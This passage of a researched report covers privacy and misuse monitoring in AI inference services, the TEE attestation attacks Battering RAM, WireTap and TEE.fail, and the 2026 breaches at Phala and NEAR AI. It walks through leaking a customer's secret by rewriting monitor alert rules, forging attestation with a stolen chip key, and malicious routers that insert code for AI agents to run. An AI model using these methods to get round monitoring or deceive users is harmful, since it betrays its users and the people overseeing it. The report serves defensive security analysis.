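Private Inference also makes PSP harder to build, because the monitoring software needs readable text. If Private Inference keeps a prompt inside a TEE and PSP then decrypts a copy on an ordinary OpenAI server, the TEE adds very little protection. To use both, OpenAI would have to run the monitoring in a TEE as well, or on the customer's machines.

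### Anthropic's safeguards for enterprises

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September 2026. According to 凤凰网, EFS stores chats in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys. Automated monitoring sends its findings straight to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read the chats. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and traffic. The company planned to introduce it in stages and make it generally available later that autumn.

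This is close to the version of PSP with customer-controlled storage, and it answers the same objection to 30-day logs on the AI company's servers. Accounts of the two systems differ on who learns about an alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity, while 凤凰网 mentions only the customer as receiving EFS's findings. If Anthropic receives nothing, EFS reveals less to the AI company than PSP does, but a warning about a malicious customer would go only to that customer.

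### How a server gets a key that no employee holds

In their 2025 design guide, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to give software a key without giving it to staff, and apply it to model weights. A thief who copied a leading model's weights could run it without safeguards or monitoring, so the company also wants to protect them from the cloud provider and its own insiders. The guide is a general design and doesn't describe how Anthropic runs Claude.

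1. The company encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key management service.
2. A TEE starts a loader, a program whose job is to load and run the model. The loader contains no secrets of its own.
3. The TEE generates a temporary key pair and sends the service an attestation report that includes the public key.
4. The service checks that the measurement is one it has approved. It encrypts the weights' key with the TEE's public key and sends it over.
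5. The TEE recovers the key and decrypts the weights.

Outside the TEE, only whoever controls the key management service sees the weights' key during this process. PSP could use the same method to release a customer's key to monitoring software.

A cloud key management service is a tempting target because a thief who takes over the company's cloud administrator account can simply edit the service's access policy to gain permission to decrypt the weights, without attacking the TEE. Running the service on the company's own machine avoids this risk, but the company then has to build it securely and connect it to the TEE over an outside network. The third option is to run the service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. However, some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the machine may have to stay on all the time to keep the key.

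Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest recording every use of the key. For the riskiest models, they also suggest keeping the service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

The guide connects these choices to five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, has defined for model weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities and should withstand attackers ranging from well-funded state hackers to the most capable governments. These levels require audited and signed code, a key that the TEE generates and keeps, and protection against physical attacks. The last requirement is difficult to meet because hardware vendors don't promise that their TEEs withstand such attacks. For models at these levels, the guide even discusses hiding the weights from the company that trained them, by training the model inside a TEE.

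Protecting the weights can be compatible with protecting users. The user, the cloud provider and the model's owner all have secrets that a dishonest loader could leak, so all three benefit from inspecting it. The owner can publish the loader safely because the same program can run many different models. Monitoring software is harder to publish, because attackers would learn from its rules what to avoid.

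### What an alert can reveal

Monitoring software that can read every chat is part of the trusted computing base, like the program that runs the model. If a bug in that software copied chat text into an error report, the text would leak even if the TEE worked perfectly.

The alerts reveal some information. If there were 16 categories and four levels of severity, an alert would have 64 possible values, or six bits, which is far too little to contain a chat. But OpenAI knows which customer each alert concerns. If a severe alert about biological weapons at a vaccine company leaked, it could damage the company even if the alert was false.

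The larger danger is that someone changes the rules. Suppose an insider wants a nine-digit social security number that appears in one customer's chats. The insider adds a rule that raises an alert if the number is below 500,000,000. Depending on the result, the next rule tests 250,000,000 or 750,000,000, and so on. Each result halves the range, so 30 results are enough to find the number without staff opening a chat, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. An insider who could choose freely among the 64 values would need only five alerts.

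OpenAI's design offers some protection because the customer receives each alert in full and might notice 15 or so strange ones, assuming the same insider can't suppress the customer's copy. Including the rules in the measured software and entering every version in a transparency log would offer stronger protection. The operator would then need a new log entry for each change, so 30 quick changes would be conspicuous.

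When safety teams discover a new kind of attack, they want to change their rules quickly and keep them secret. The operator could publish only a hash of the rules and let independent auditors read them, much as Meta publishes hashes of the models it keeps private. But a classifier is often a neural network, and auditors can't read its weights as a list of rules. They can test it on many examples and still miss an unusual phrase that its maker trained it to flag.

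In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates among the unsolved problems of these designs. The others include appeals, incidents and where to draw trust boundaries.

### Privacy with safety, or scanning

Tetali nevertheless argues that private infrastructure can improve both safety and privacy. Encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without making human access routine, and they let outsiders check more than a written policy does. This argument is persuasive for a company that now has 30 days of readable logs on OpenAI's servers, because its chats would still go through a misuse check but far fewer people could read them.

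For a company that already had ZDR, PSP means that software now reads its chats a second time, for OpenAI's purposes, and compares them with earlier ones. Knodel and colleagues wanted any server that processes encrypted messages to use the content only for the user's own request, and misuse monitoring goes beyond that. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* also includes abuse monitoring among the things that users of private services must still trust.

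Critics raised a similar objection in 2021, when Apple proposed having iPhones check photos for known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. They argued that the system could be adapted to search for other content, and that governments would ask for this. Apple dropped the plan the following year. PSP has the same weakness, since adding a category of forbidden content takes much less work than building the system.

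A chatbot's operator, however, supplies the answers, including any working attack code, whereas a messaging app only carries what people write to each other. It therefore seems reasonable for the company to take some interest in what its product does.

That interest grows with the model's abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. A single customer could do a great deal of damage with such a model before anyone noticed, and strict encryption would make the misuse harder to notice. A service like Bel-0 could run a misuse detector on encrypted chats, but only the user could decrypt the result.

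This argument is much weaker for services that use open-weight models. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring can download such a model and run it privately, so encrypting Confer's chats gives criminals little they couldn't already get. The argument applies mainly to models available only through their makers, which are the ones OpenAI and Anthropic want to protect.

A filter inside the TEE can block a dangerous answer without reporting it. If the TEE keeps an encrypted history, it can also look for patterns over several weeks and then refuse further requests. If refusals never left the TEE, the operator would learn nothing about the chats, and changes to the alert rules couldn't expose the customer's secrets. However, a blocked attacker could open another account, and the police would never hear about a serious plan. OpenAI's category and severity signal is a compromise between blocking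 without reporting and full access. It is defensible for the most capable models, provided outsiders can check the rules.

### What a court could obtain

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that the New York Times obtained an order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, but people often describe themselves in what they write. Earlier in the case, from May to September 2025, the court had required OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said at the time that this didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

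The 20 million conversations came from consumer accounts. None of the new business systems would have kept a single one of them from the court. If similar conversations had taken place under each design, this is roughly what would have been available:

| Design | From the AI company | From the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT | Stored chats | The same chats, through the account |
| OpenAI's default business terms | Up to 30 days of chats | Any logs it keeps |
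| ZDR with PSP | Alert categories and severities | Stored chats and full alerts |
| Private Retention with PSP | Chats, if OpenAI can use the key | Any logs it keeps, and perhaps the key |
| Private Inference without stored chats | Account records | Any logs it keeps |
| Anthropic's EFS | Account records | Stored chats and alerts |

PSP and EFS thus move the evidence to the customer. This suits a bank that wants to answer legal demands itself rather than find out later that its supplier has answered them. It may be less suitable for a law firm that previously kept no record of its prompts, because an opponent could now request its searchable archive.

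The move may also leave the records within reach of a legal demand to OpenAI. American courts can order a party to produce records in its "possession, custody, or control". If OpenAI's software has standing permission to decrypt a customer's archive, a lawyer could argue that OpenAI controls the archive, wherever it is stored. That argument is harder to make if only a TEE can use the key, or if the software runs on the customer's side.

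A court might also order a company to begin recording. In 2007, an American judge ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to keep visitor data that had existed only in its servers' memory. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the government withdrew after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. The British government issued its 2025 order to Apple under a different law. These cases suggest that a company might be forced to change its software.

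How well a customer could detect such a change depends on the design. Under ZDR alone, OpenAI could start saving one customer's prompts on its ordinary servers, and the customer would see nothing unusual. With Private Inference, new server software would have a new measurement, which the customer's software could reject. But if the measurement doesn't cover the monitoring rules, an agency can ask for one more category of alert without needing new server software.

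## Physical attacks on trusted hardware

OpenAI's Private Inference, Confer and Meta's Private Processing all rely on a signature from a chip, which can be trusted only while the chip's signing key stays secret. In autumn 2025, two teams of university researchers published three physical attacks on such chips, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. TEE.fail extracted a signing key from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, then used the key to make unprotected machines pass as genuine TEEs.

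### Three attacks through the memory slot

In all three attacks, the researchers put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot on the server's motherboard. The processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to memory, so only ciphertext passes through the interposer.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer generation |
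| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Redirects memory traffic | Records it | Records it |
| Main result | Access to protected memory | A stolen SGX attestation key | A stolen key for SGX and TDX attestation |

Jesse De Meulemeester, David Oswald, Ingrid Verbauwhede and Jo Van Bulck built Battering RAM at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. KU Leuven says the attack needs limited physical access to a server's motherboard. The team's earlier attack, BadRAM, made two memory addresses point to the same location, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM uses an interposer that behaves normally at first and later redirects addresses, so startup checks don't catch it. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack affects all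 DDR4 systems that use these TEEs.

Alex Seto, Oytun Kuday Duran, Samy Amer and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC developed WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they used second-hand electronics. SGX is Intel's older TEE technology, which protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine.

Most of the same people then extended the method to current servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), which tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000, but the researchers say a hobbyist could build theirs with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. *TEE.fail* matters most for AI chats because its attack works against TDX, which OpenPcc and Apple's nodes in Google Cloud use. TDX attestation depends on a small SGX program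 from Intel, and the researchers stole that program's key.

The attack also required modifying the server's operating system, so a visitor who slips into the server room can't carry it out alone. A company that runs its own data centre has access to both the hardware and the operating system.

### Why encrypted memory leaks

Intel's server processors encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS, in which the ciphertext *C* depends on three things:

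*C* = E(*K*, *A*, *P*)

Here *K* is the key, *A* is the memory address and *P* is the plaintext. The key stays the same while the machine runs, so a program that writes the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address and overwrites it for each of four patients. Someone who records the memory traffic gets four ciphertexts, shortened here to 5C, 5C, E1 and 5C. They can't decrypt these, but they know that the first, second and fourth patients gave the same answer. If they learn one patient's answer some other way, they know all four.

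In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2025) describes this as building a dictionary. Each 16-byte block of memory has its own dictionary. A block of random data has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to collect, but data with few possible values is at risk. Although an encryption key is a long random number, software often processes it in small pieces that each have only a few possible values, and the repetitions can reveal these pieces one by one. This works even against "constant-time" code, which programmers write so that its timing reveals nothing about the keys.

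The remedy is to add a counter *n* that increases with every write:

*C* = E(*K*, *A*, *n*, *P*)

Including a counter in the encryption makes the same answer produce a different ciphertext each time. If the processor also checks the data's integrity, the counter provides freshness, meaning that the processor can tell current data from an old copy. Without freshness, an attacker can restore an old ciphertext and the processor will accept it. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the two attacks are complementary, with WireTap focusing mainly on confidentiality and Battering RAM on integrity.

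Intel's SGX for desktop computers varied its encryption with every write. Intel gave this up on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. If every 64 bytes needed an eight-byte counter, a terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes of counters, and the processor would have to protect those from replay too.

### A forged report in the handshake

A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one machine's memory. The TEE.fail setup could observe only one of the server's 16 memory channels, and dictionaries work poorly on varied text such as prompts. The leak also stops when somebody removes the interposer, but an attacker can use a stolen key on any computer long afterward.

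Confer's handshake shows the effect. Suppose a service like Confer runs on Intel TDX, and an attacker has stolen the attestation key of one Intel server. The attacker generates a private key *m* and a public key *mG* on an ordinary computer, then writes a report and signs it with the stolen key. The user's page makes its three checks:

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the chip maker | Passes | Intel certified the stolen key |
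| The report identifies the key in the handshake | Passes | The attacker wrote *mG* into the report |
| The measurement is in the transparency log | Passes | The attacker copied it from the log |

The signature check no longer shows that genuine hardware put the values in the report, and the other two checks only compare those values. The page now agrees on session keys with the attacker's computer and sends it the question about lithium.

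Unlike altered software, a forged report needs no new log entry that auditors could question. Reproducible builds don't help either, because the attacker isn't running the published software.

The attacker still needs to receive the user's connection. An outsider would have to divert it from the real service and get past TLS, so a stolen key is most useful to the operator, its hosting company or an intruder in the front end.

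An attacker who has extracted one chip's attestation key can use it for any number of fake machines. In a fleet of 10,000 genuine machines, an attacker who also controlled the load balancer could add 10,000 fake ones and receive half of all requests. All the fakes would present the same chip's certificate, so someone who collected many attestation reports might notice, but a single user wouldn't.

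AMD's attestation keys are harder to reach with an interposer. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that Intel's are in main memory during use, which exposes them to this attack. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues instead extracted signing keys from ordinary encryption software running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still read the ciphertext on the memory bus.

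If Confer's long-term private key *c* leaked from memory, the operator could still use a genuine report to impersonate the virtual machine in a handshake. The researchers demonstrated the leak with signing keys rather than key-exchange keys like *c*, so the attack might need adapting. Meta's machines generate a new key pair for each connection, so an attacker would have to extract a key for every conversation.

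### How GPU attestation falls too

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, without breaking the GPU. This works because the user's app usually leaves the GPU check to software in the virtual machine, and if the virtual machine is fake, the attacker controls that software.

The researchers tried this on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running programs in TDX. One target, a web interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. A chatbot's user could therefore receive valid evidence from two chip makers while an ordinary GPU processed the prompt.

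The researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts, without forging a report. The network gave all its participating machines the same master key. The researchers extracted a private key from one machine's SGX enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network. A chat service whose machines all shared one long-lived decryption key would have the same weakness. Giving each machine its own key limits the damage.

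### The chip makers' replies

After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption, as it had stated in 2021, and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the third attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

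These replies match the documentation. In its technical paper, Intel promises only partial confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against replay. However, customers use TEEs to keep out the cloud provider, a purpose Schneier on Security also describes. The essay *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth*, on the blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), argues that physical attacks are hardly exotic because cloud providers have physical access to every server they operate.

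I think the makers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable when the insider is a single employee of a large cloud company, but not when it is the company itself. Employees who control the hypervisor usually can't enter the server room. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* calls the big clouds' defences against physical attacks extremely robust. However, the company controls the guards and cameras, so they can't stop the company itself. The article also leaves open whether a government could compel a cloud provider to attack its own TEEs.

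A chat service that runs its own data centre and promises that "not even we" can read the chats therefore promises more than the chip makers do.

### What 2026 changed

The three attacks still work against the processors the researchers tested. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the encryption engine of current processors with an update. In September 2026, Sakurai said that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic.

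Chip makers can repair many other flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) identified five vulnerabilities, the worst of which let a malicious hypervisor take over a virtual machine completely. Intel distributed the fixes between September and December 2025. After the flaws became public in February, Intel planned to begin letting clients check through attestation whether a machine has the fixes.

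An attack on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, shows how this kind of repair can fail. AMD gives each chip a secret root seed and derives a different signing key for each firmware version. In simplified form, each version's seed is the hash of the next one up:

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ)

A chip with version 5 can calculate the seeds for versions 4 and 3, but not for version 6, because nobody can reverse the hash. If attackers break version 5, AMD can release version 6 and clients can reject anything older. This depends on keeping the root seed secret, because anyone who has it can calculate every version's key.

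In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted that root seed using software alone. They needed full control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

SEV-SNP is supposed to stop hostile administrators, so AMD can't dismiss this as a physical attack. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This answer is weak. AMD protected SEV-SNP users from that vulnerability by letting them reject old firmware, but someone with the root seed can claim to have the newest firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan, so a cautious chat app could refuse to use Milan servers.

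In March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel consumer chip. The key comes from fuses, tiny switches that the factory sets permanently, so no update can replace it. According to Unmitigated Risk, nobody has shown the same attack on current server chips.

### Revoking a key that nobody knows is missing

A chip maker can revoke a compromised key, and apps that check the revocation list will refuse it. But somebody has to discover the theft first. The server in the TEE.fail study still had Intel's "UpToDate" status while the researchers were extracting its key.

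An attacker doesn't need access to the victim's data centre. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) points out that an attacker could buy an AMD processor just to extract its key, then use the key against virtual machines on other servers. The same problem affects anyone who buys used hardware, because locking up a server after installation can't undo an earlier theft of its key. Five years later, a user named Elod asked on Intel's forum, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, how to restore trust in a processor whose key someone may have stolen months before it was installed.

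Sakurai suggests that the new owner reset the platform's information when installing the machine, for instance with Intel's SGX Factory Reset. This seems sensible, but apps would presumably also have to stop accepting the old key.

Chip makers are also a risk because, according to Sakurai, the maker knows each chip's attestation key or the secret behind it. A list of approved chips wouldn't stop someone who copied those secrets, because they could forge an attestation that names a chip on the list.

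### Proving where a machine stands

Most of the new defences try to establish that a server is in a guarded building. Every major TEE has a chip number that appears in its attestation report or certificates. Intel's scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), uses such a number as follows:

1. The owner of a server reads its number.
2. The owner signs a statement that the machine with this number belongs to it.
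3. The user's app, or a service acting for it, checks the attestation as usual and then looks for a matching statement from an owner it trusts.

This stops the forged report in the example above. Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to one chip, and if that chip belongs to the attacker, no trusted owner has signed for it. An attacker who steals the key from a chip on a trusted owner's list can still forge reports.

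The statements can also go out of date. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describe a format with no built-in way to withdraw a statement. They advise owners to keep each statement's lifetime short, but the default in Intel's software is five years. If a company sold a server two years into that period, the server could still appear to belong to the company for another three.

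Sakurai proposes a similar system, TEE Anchor, that works with chips from several makers and lets owners revoke their statements. It added about five milliseconds to each check in tests with Intel chips. AMD already offers cloud providers signing keys that identify the provider as the source of a report. However, Shen and Qin explain that these keys reach a machine through a channel secured by the chip's own key, so they are no safer than the chip.

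*Mind the Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the data centre's operator. The scheme uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that can have its own flaws. The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further and asks several independent organisations to verify where a machine is, sometimes by sending a witness. The organisations add the machine to a shared register by majority vote.

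Sakurai criticises the Alliance's method as costly compared with TEE Anchor, where each owner signs for its own machines. That is a fair point for a bank checking its own servers. But the outside witness is worth paying for if someone distrusts a chat operator, because the operator's signature is only its own claim about its own building.

| Defence | What it adds | What the user must also trust |
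|---|---|---|
| Owner's statement (POE, TEE Anchor) | Excludes chips outside the owner's fleet | The owner's guards and records |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Links the virtual machine to a data centre | The data centre's operator and the TPM |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Lets outsiders verify the location | A majority of the Alliance's members |
| Guarded data centre | Makes tampering harder | The staff, and any government that can give them orders |
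| Memory integrity checks | Detect many changes to memory | Nobody new |
| Attestation from two vendors | Requires an attacker to defeat both | The link between the two reports |

Integrity checks are attractive because they involve no new party. Newer Intel Xeon processors can store a 28-bit check value with every 64 bytes of memory, so a random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but it doesn't prevent replay. It also leaves the encryption unchanged, so an attacker who only observes memory traffic can still build a dictionary of encrypted values.

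Requiring reports from two vendors protects against a stolen key better than requiring one, but only if the app can tell that both reports describe the same machine. In the TEE.fail study, a fake machine had evidence from both Intel and NVIDIA, but the second report added no protection because it came from another computer. Apple requires two vendors for the parts of Private Cloud Compute that run in Google's data centres, and its public ledger of approved hardware matters as much as the second signature for this reason.

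Dividing control between companies also helps. Apple and Google each control only part of Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers, whereas users of Private Processing have to trust Meta alone not to attack its own hardware.

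## The November 2026 failures at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

In November 2026, serious failures came to light at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, which all sell TEE-based private inference. Phala ran a production server with its protections bypassed, NEAR AI ran vulnerable software inside a working TEE, and Venice left a key outside the encryption. None of these failures involved broken hardware, unlike the physical attacks of 2025, which required somebody to open a server and attach equipment to it. Phala's failure emerged from a much broader study of who reads the prompts people send to AI companies.

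### Two million prompts with fake secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, led the study. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that his team planted canary tokens in two million prompts. A canary token is a fake secret that raises an alarm when somebody uses it. The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November, according to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026). Each prompt contained a unique token, such as a web address, a password or a key to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. If somebody tried a key, the team could tell which prompt that person had read and which company had received it.

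An alarm proves that somebody read the prompt, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nobody did, because a thief may never try the planted keys. Suppose a thief copies 1% of a provider's requests and tries 10% of the keys in them. Each planted key then has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm. Two hundred prompts would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of exposing the thief, and 5,000 would have a 99% chance, which is why the campaign had to be so large.

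The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into three inference providers, companies that run AI models for other businesses. The earliest break-in began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about the attackers until the researchers told them. In the largest case, the researchers sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys as bait during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker copied every request. Somebody tested some of the keys within hours. Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the providers handled them alongside the bait.

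Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. A private inference service should have only ciphertext at that point.

Other stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention (ZDR), which Moore said doesn't help "when the attacker is already inside". The theft doesn't prove that the providers broke their promise not to store prompts, because an attacker can copy prompts as they arrive.

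### Resellers the customer never sees

Many customers reach inference providers through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which accepts requests for many models and passes each one to another company. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, points out that the companies behind the gateway determine whether anyone logs a prompt. A prompt may pass through several of these companies in turn, and each can normally read everything.

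Moore's team found a marketplace where sellers offered models at the lowest prices and logged the requests they received. The sellers seemed to be individuals with home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them manually. The same seller tested an AWS key that the team had sent through a different service. That service had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, and has since told Dragos that it stopped. When the team traced about 2,000 routes, it found several hundred systems that it couldn't identify.

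Live Bitcoin News' *LLM Routers Are Stealing Crypto* describes a similar test of 428 gateways by researchers at UC Santa Barbara. Seventeen (4%) touched AWS keys the researchers had planted, and nine inserted malicious code into the traffic. Inserted code may be worse than eavesdropping for people who use AI agents, since an agent may run it on its user's computer.

According to The Hacker News, a Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name also kept parts of prompts. It fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". It also fetched links from prompts sent to American companies that hosted its models, so those companies were passing prompts back to the lab.

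MiniMax, a Chinese developer, responded to OpenRouter's findings on 24 November. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese edition of the anoni.net article, summarises the company's reply. MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged the addresses and automatically opened some of them. It said it had turned this off on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the addresses and found no other disclosure of prompts or answers in the requests it checked.

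That explanation is plausible for automated visits, since security software often opens links to look for malware. But a web address can be a secret, for example if it opens a private document, and storing it means keeping part of the prompt. Automated scanning doesn't explain one of Moore's other cases. Twenty-four days after the team sent a prompt, somebody posted the link it contained in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy of the prompt.

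### How OpenRouter responded

OpenRouter said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 "endpoints", meaning particular models at particular providers. Some had appeared in the researchers' findings, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. The study found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

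OpenRouter is adapting Moore's method to keep testing its providers, and it is checking whether they forward requests to anyone else. An endpoint has to pass these checks to regain its ZDR status. This suggests that the status previously rested mostly on providers' own claims.

By 1 December, OpenRouter still hadn't named the three companies it removed. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Their removal doesn't show that attackers had broken into all three, since the study also found providers that ignored their own data policies. OpenRouter's list of public notices includes reports from Phala and Together, and the title of Together's report refers to leaked prompts from June and July.

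### Phala's server in bypass mode

Phala's inclusion on that list was awkward because it runs only private inference. A TEE is supposed to provide technical evidence that a company follows its ZDR policy, so that customers don't have to rely on the company's word.

According to Miller, a TEE should have stopped the theft that Moore's study uncovered, but the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets programmers test software without the usual security checks. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic passed through software in a bypass mode.

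An honest attestation could not have shown that the bypassed server was properly protected. However, a user's app may never see the attestation of the machine that runs the model. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, describes how this works when Venice sends a prompt to Phala:

1. The user's software checks the attestation of a gateway that Phala runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine, and encrypts the prompt to it.
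2. The gateway decrypts the prompt.
3. The gateway checks the attestation of another machine, the inference router, and sends the prompt there over TLS.
4. The router passes the prompt to a machine with a GPU.

The user relies on each machine to check the next. Bednar's audit found that on Venice's route the gateway recorded the result of its check but didn't enforce it, although he initially describes the gateway's code as refusing to continue if the check fails. If a bypassed server stood behind such a gateway, the user could receive a valid attestation of the gateway, and the prompt would still go to the unprotected server.

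Customers assumed that Phala processed all their prompts inside a TEE. Those who came through OpenRouter had probably never checked this, since a normal request reaches the gateway in readable form. Until 11 November, OpenRouter supplied most of Phala's traffic, 40 to 75 billion tokens a day. It supplied none after that date.

If Phala was one of Moore's three breached providers, as Miller's account implies, somebody certainly read prompts there, because the thief could not have got the planted secrets any other way. The study can't show how many real customers' prompts the thief also read.

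Miller notes that TEE services are overrepresented among the three removed providers, since together they carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. That comparison makes them look worse than they are, because OpenRouter removes whole companies, and TEE services make up a larger share of its companies than of its traffic. Three cases are also too few to support a conclusion about the technology. Ordinary providers had trouble in the same weeks. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a breach at the inference provider Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

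### NEAR AI's unlocked control route

At NEAR AI, the TEE was switched on and worked as designed. The company ran models inside it with SGLang, an open-source inference engine. SGLang has control routes, which are server addresses that accept administrators' commands instead of chat messages. One of these routes updates the model's weights and can run code contained in the data it receives. It is supposed to require an administrator's password.

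Miller found that NEAR AI's configuration files had never set that password. NEAR AI's own proxy, which receives users' requests, should still have kept outsiders away from the control routes, but a flaw let an outside request through. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker combined the two weaknesses to run code on an inference server.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, acknowledges that the attacker could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. It explains that confidential computing hardware keeps out the operator and the host, but didn't prevent this because the attacker's code was running inside the protected environment, where prompts are readable.

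The attacker then moved from the inference server into the rest of the company's infrastructure:

| Data | What NEAR AI reported |
|---|---|
| Requests on the inference server | The attacker could have observed them on 8 November |
| Account details of about 100 Private Chat users | The attacker downloaded them |
| Stored Private Chat conversations and files | No sign of access |
| Chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents | The attacker retrieved them |
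| API keys of two cloud customers | Logs exposed them |

The 18 agents ran on an older system outside the TEE, and NEAR AI had already retired Private Chat. The confirmed thefts therefore came from systems that customers of the confidential service may never have used. NEAR AI confirmed only that the attacker had an opportunity to read the confidential prompts. It may be hard to find out which ones the attacker read, if any, because a confidential server should keep no record of its prompts.

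NEAR AI mentions only 8 November, whereas Miller gives a range that begins on 6 November. Someone who sent a confidential prompt on 7 November can't tell from these accounts whether the attacker already had access.

The attestation had correctly identified the software on a genuine chip, and that software included SGLang. The attack would not have changed a measurement taken at launch. NEAR AI also published its code, dependencies and configuration files, so anybody could have seen that the password was missing. A valid attestation guaranteed that nobody else could read customers' prompts only if the published software had no exploitable flaw, but customers took the guarantee to be unconditional.

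NEAR AI revoked all sessions and administrators' credentials, took Private Chat offline, installed a fix on all its inference servers and reported the flaw to SGLang. It now rightly promises to examine the inference software as rigorously as the TEE. But its report describes the cause only as a vulnerability in SGLang, without mentioning the missing password or the flaw in NEAR AI's own proxy. Other companies that run SGLang need to know about the password, because setting one may protect them.

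The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) adds that NEAR AI had not said which versions of SGLang were affected, or whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. The company told users who hadn't heard from it that they didn't need to do anything.

People can also use NEAR AI without knowing it. The browser maker Brave uses NEAR AI's TEEs to run the model GLM 5.3 Flash for its assistant, Leo, and NEAR AI hadn't said whether the breached server handled Leo's chats. One of the configuration files that Miller cites as evidence of the missing password is for the same model. The other configuration files had no password either, so this doesn't show that anybody read Leo's chats.

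### Venice's replaceable key

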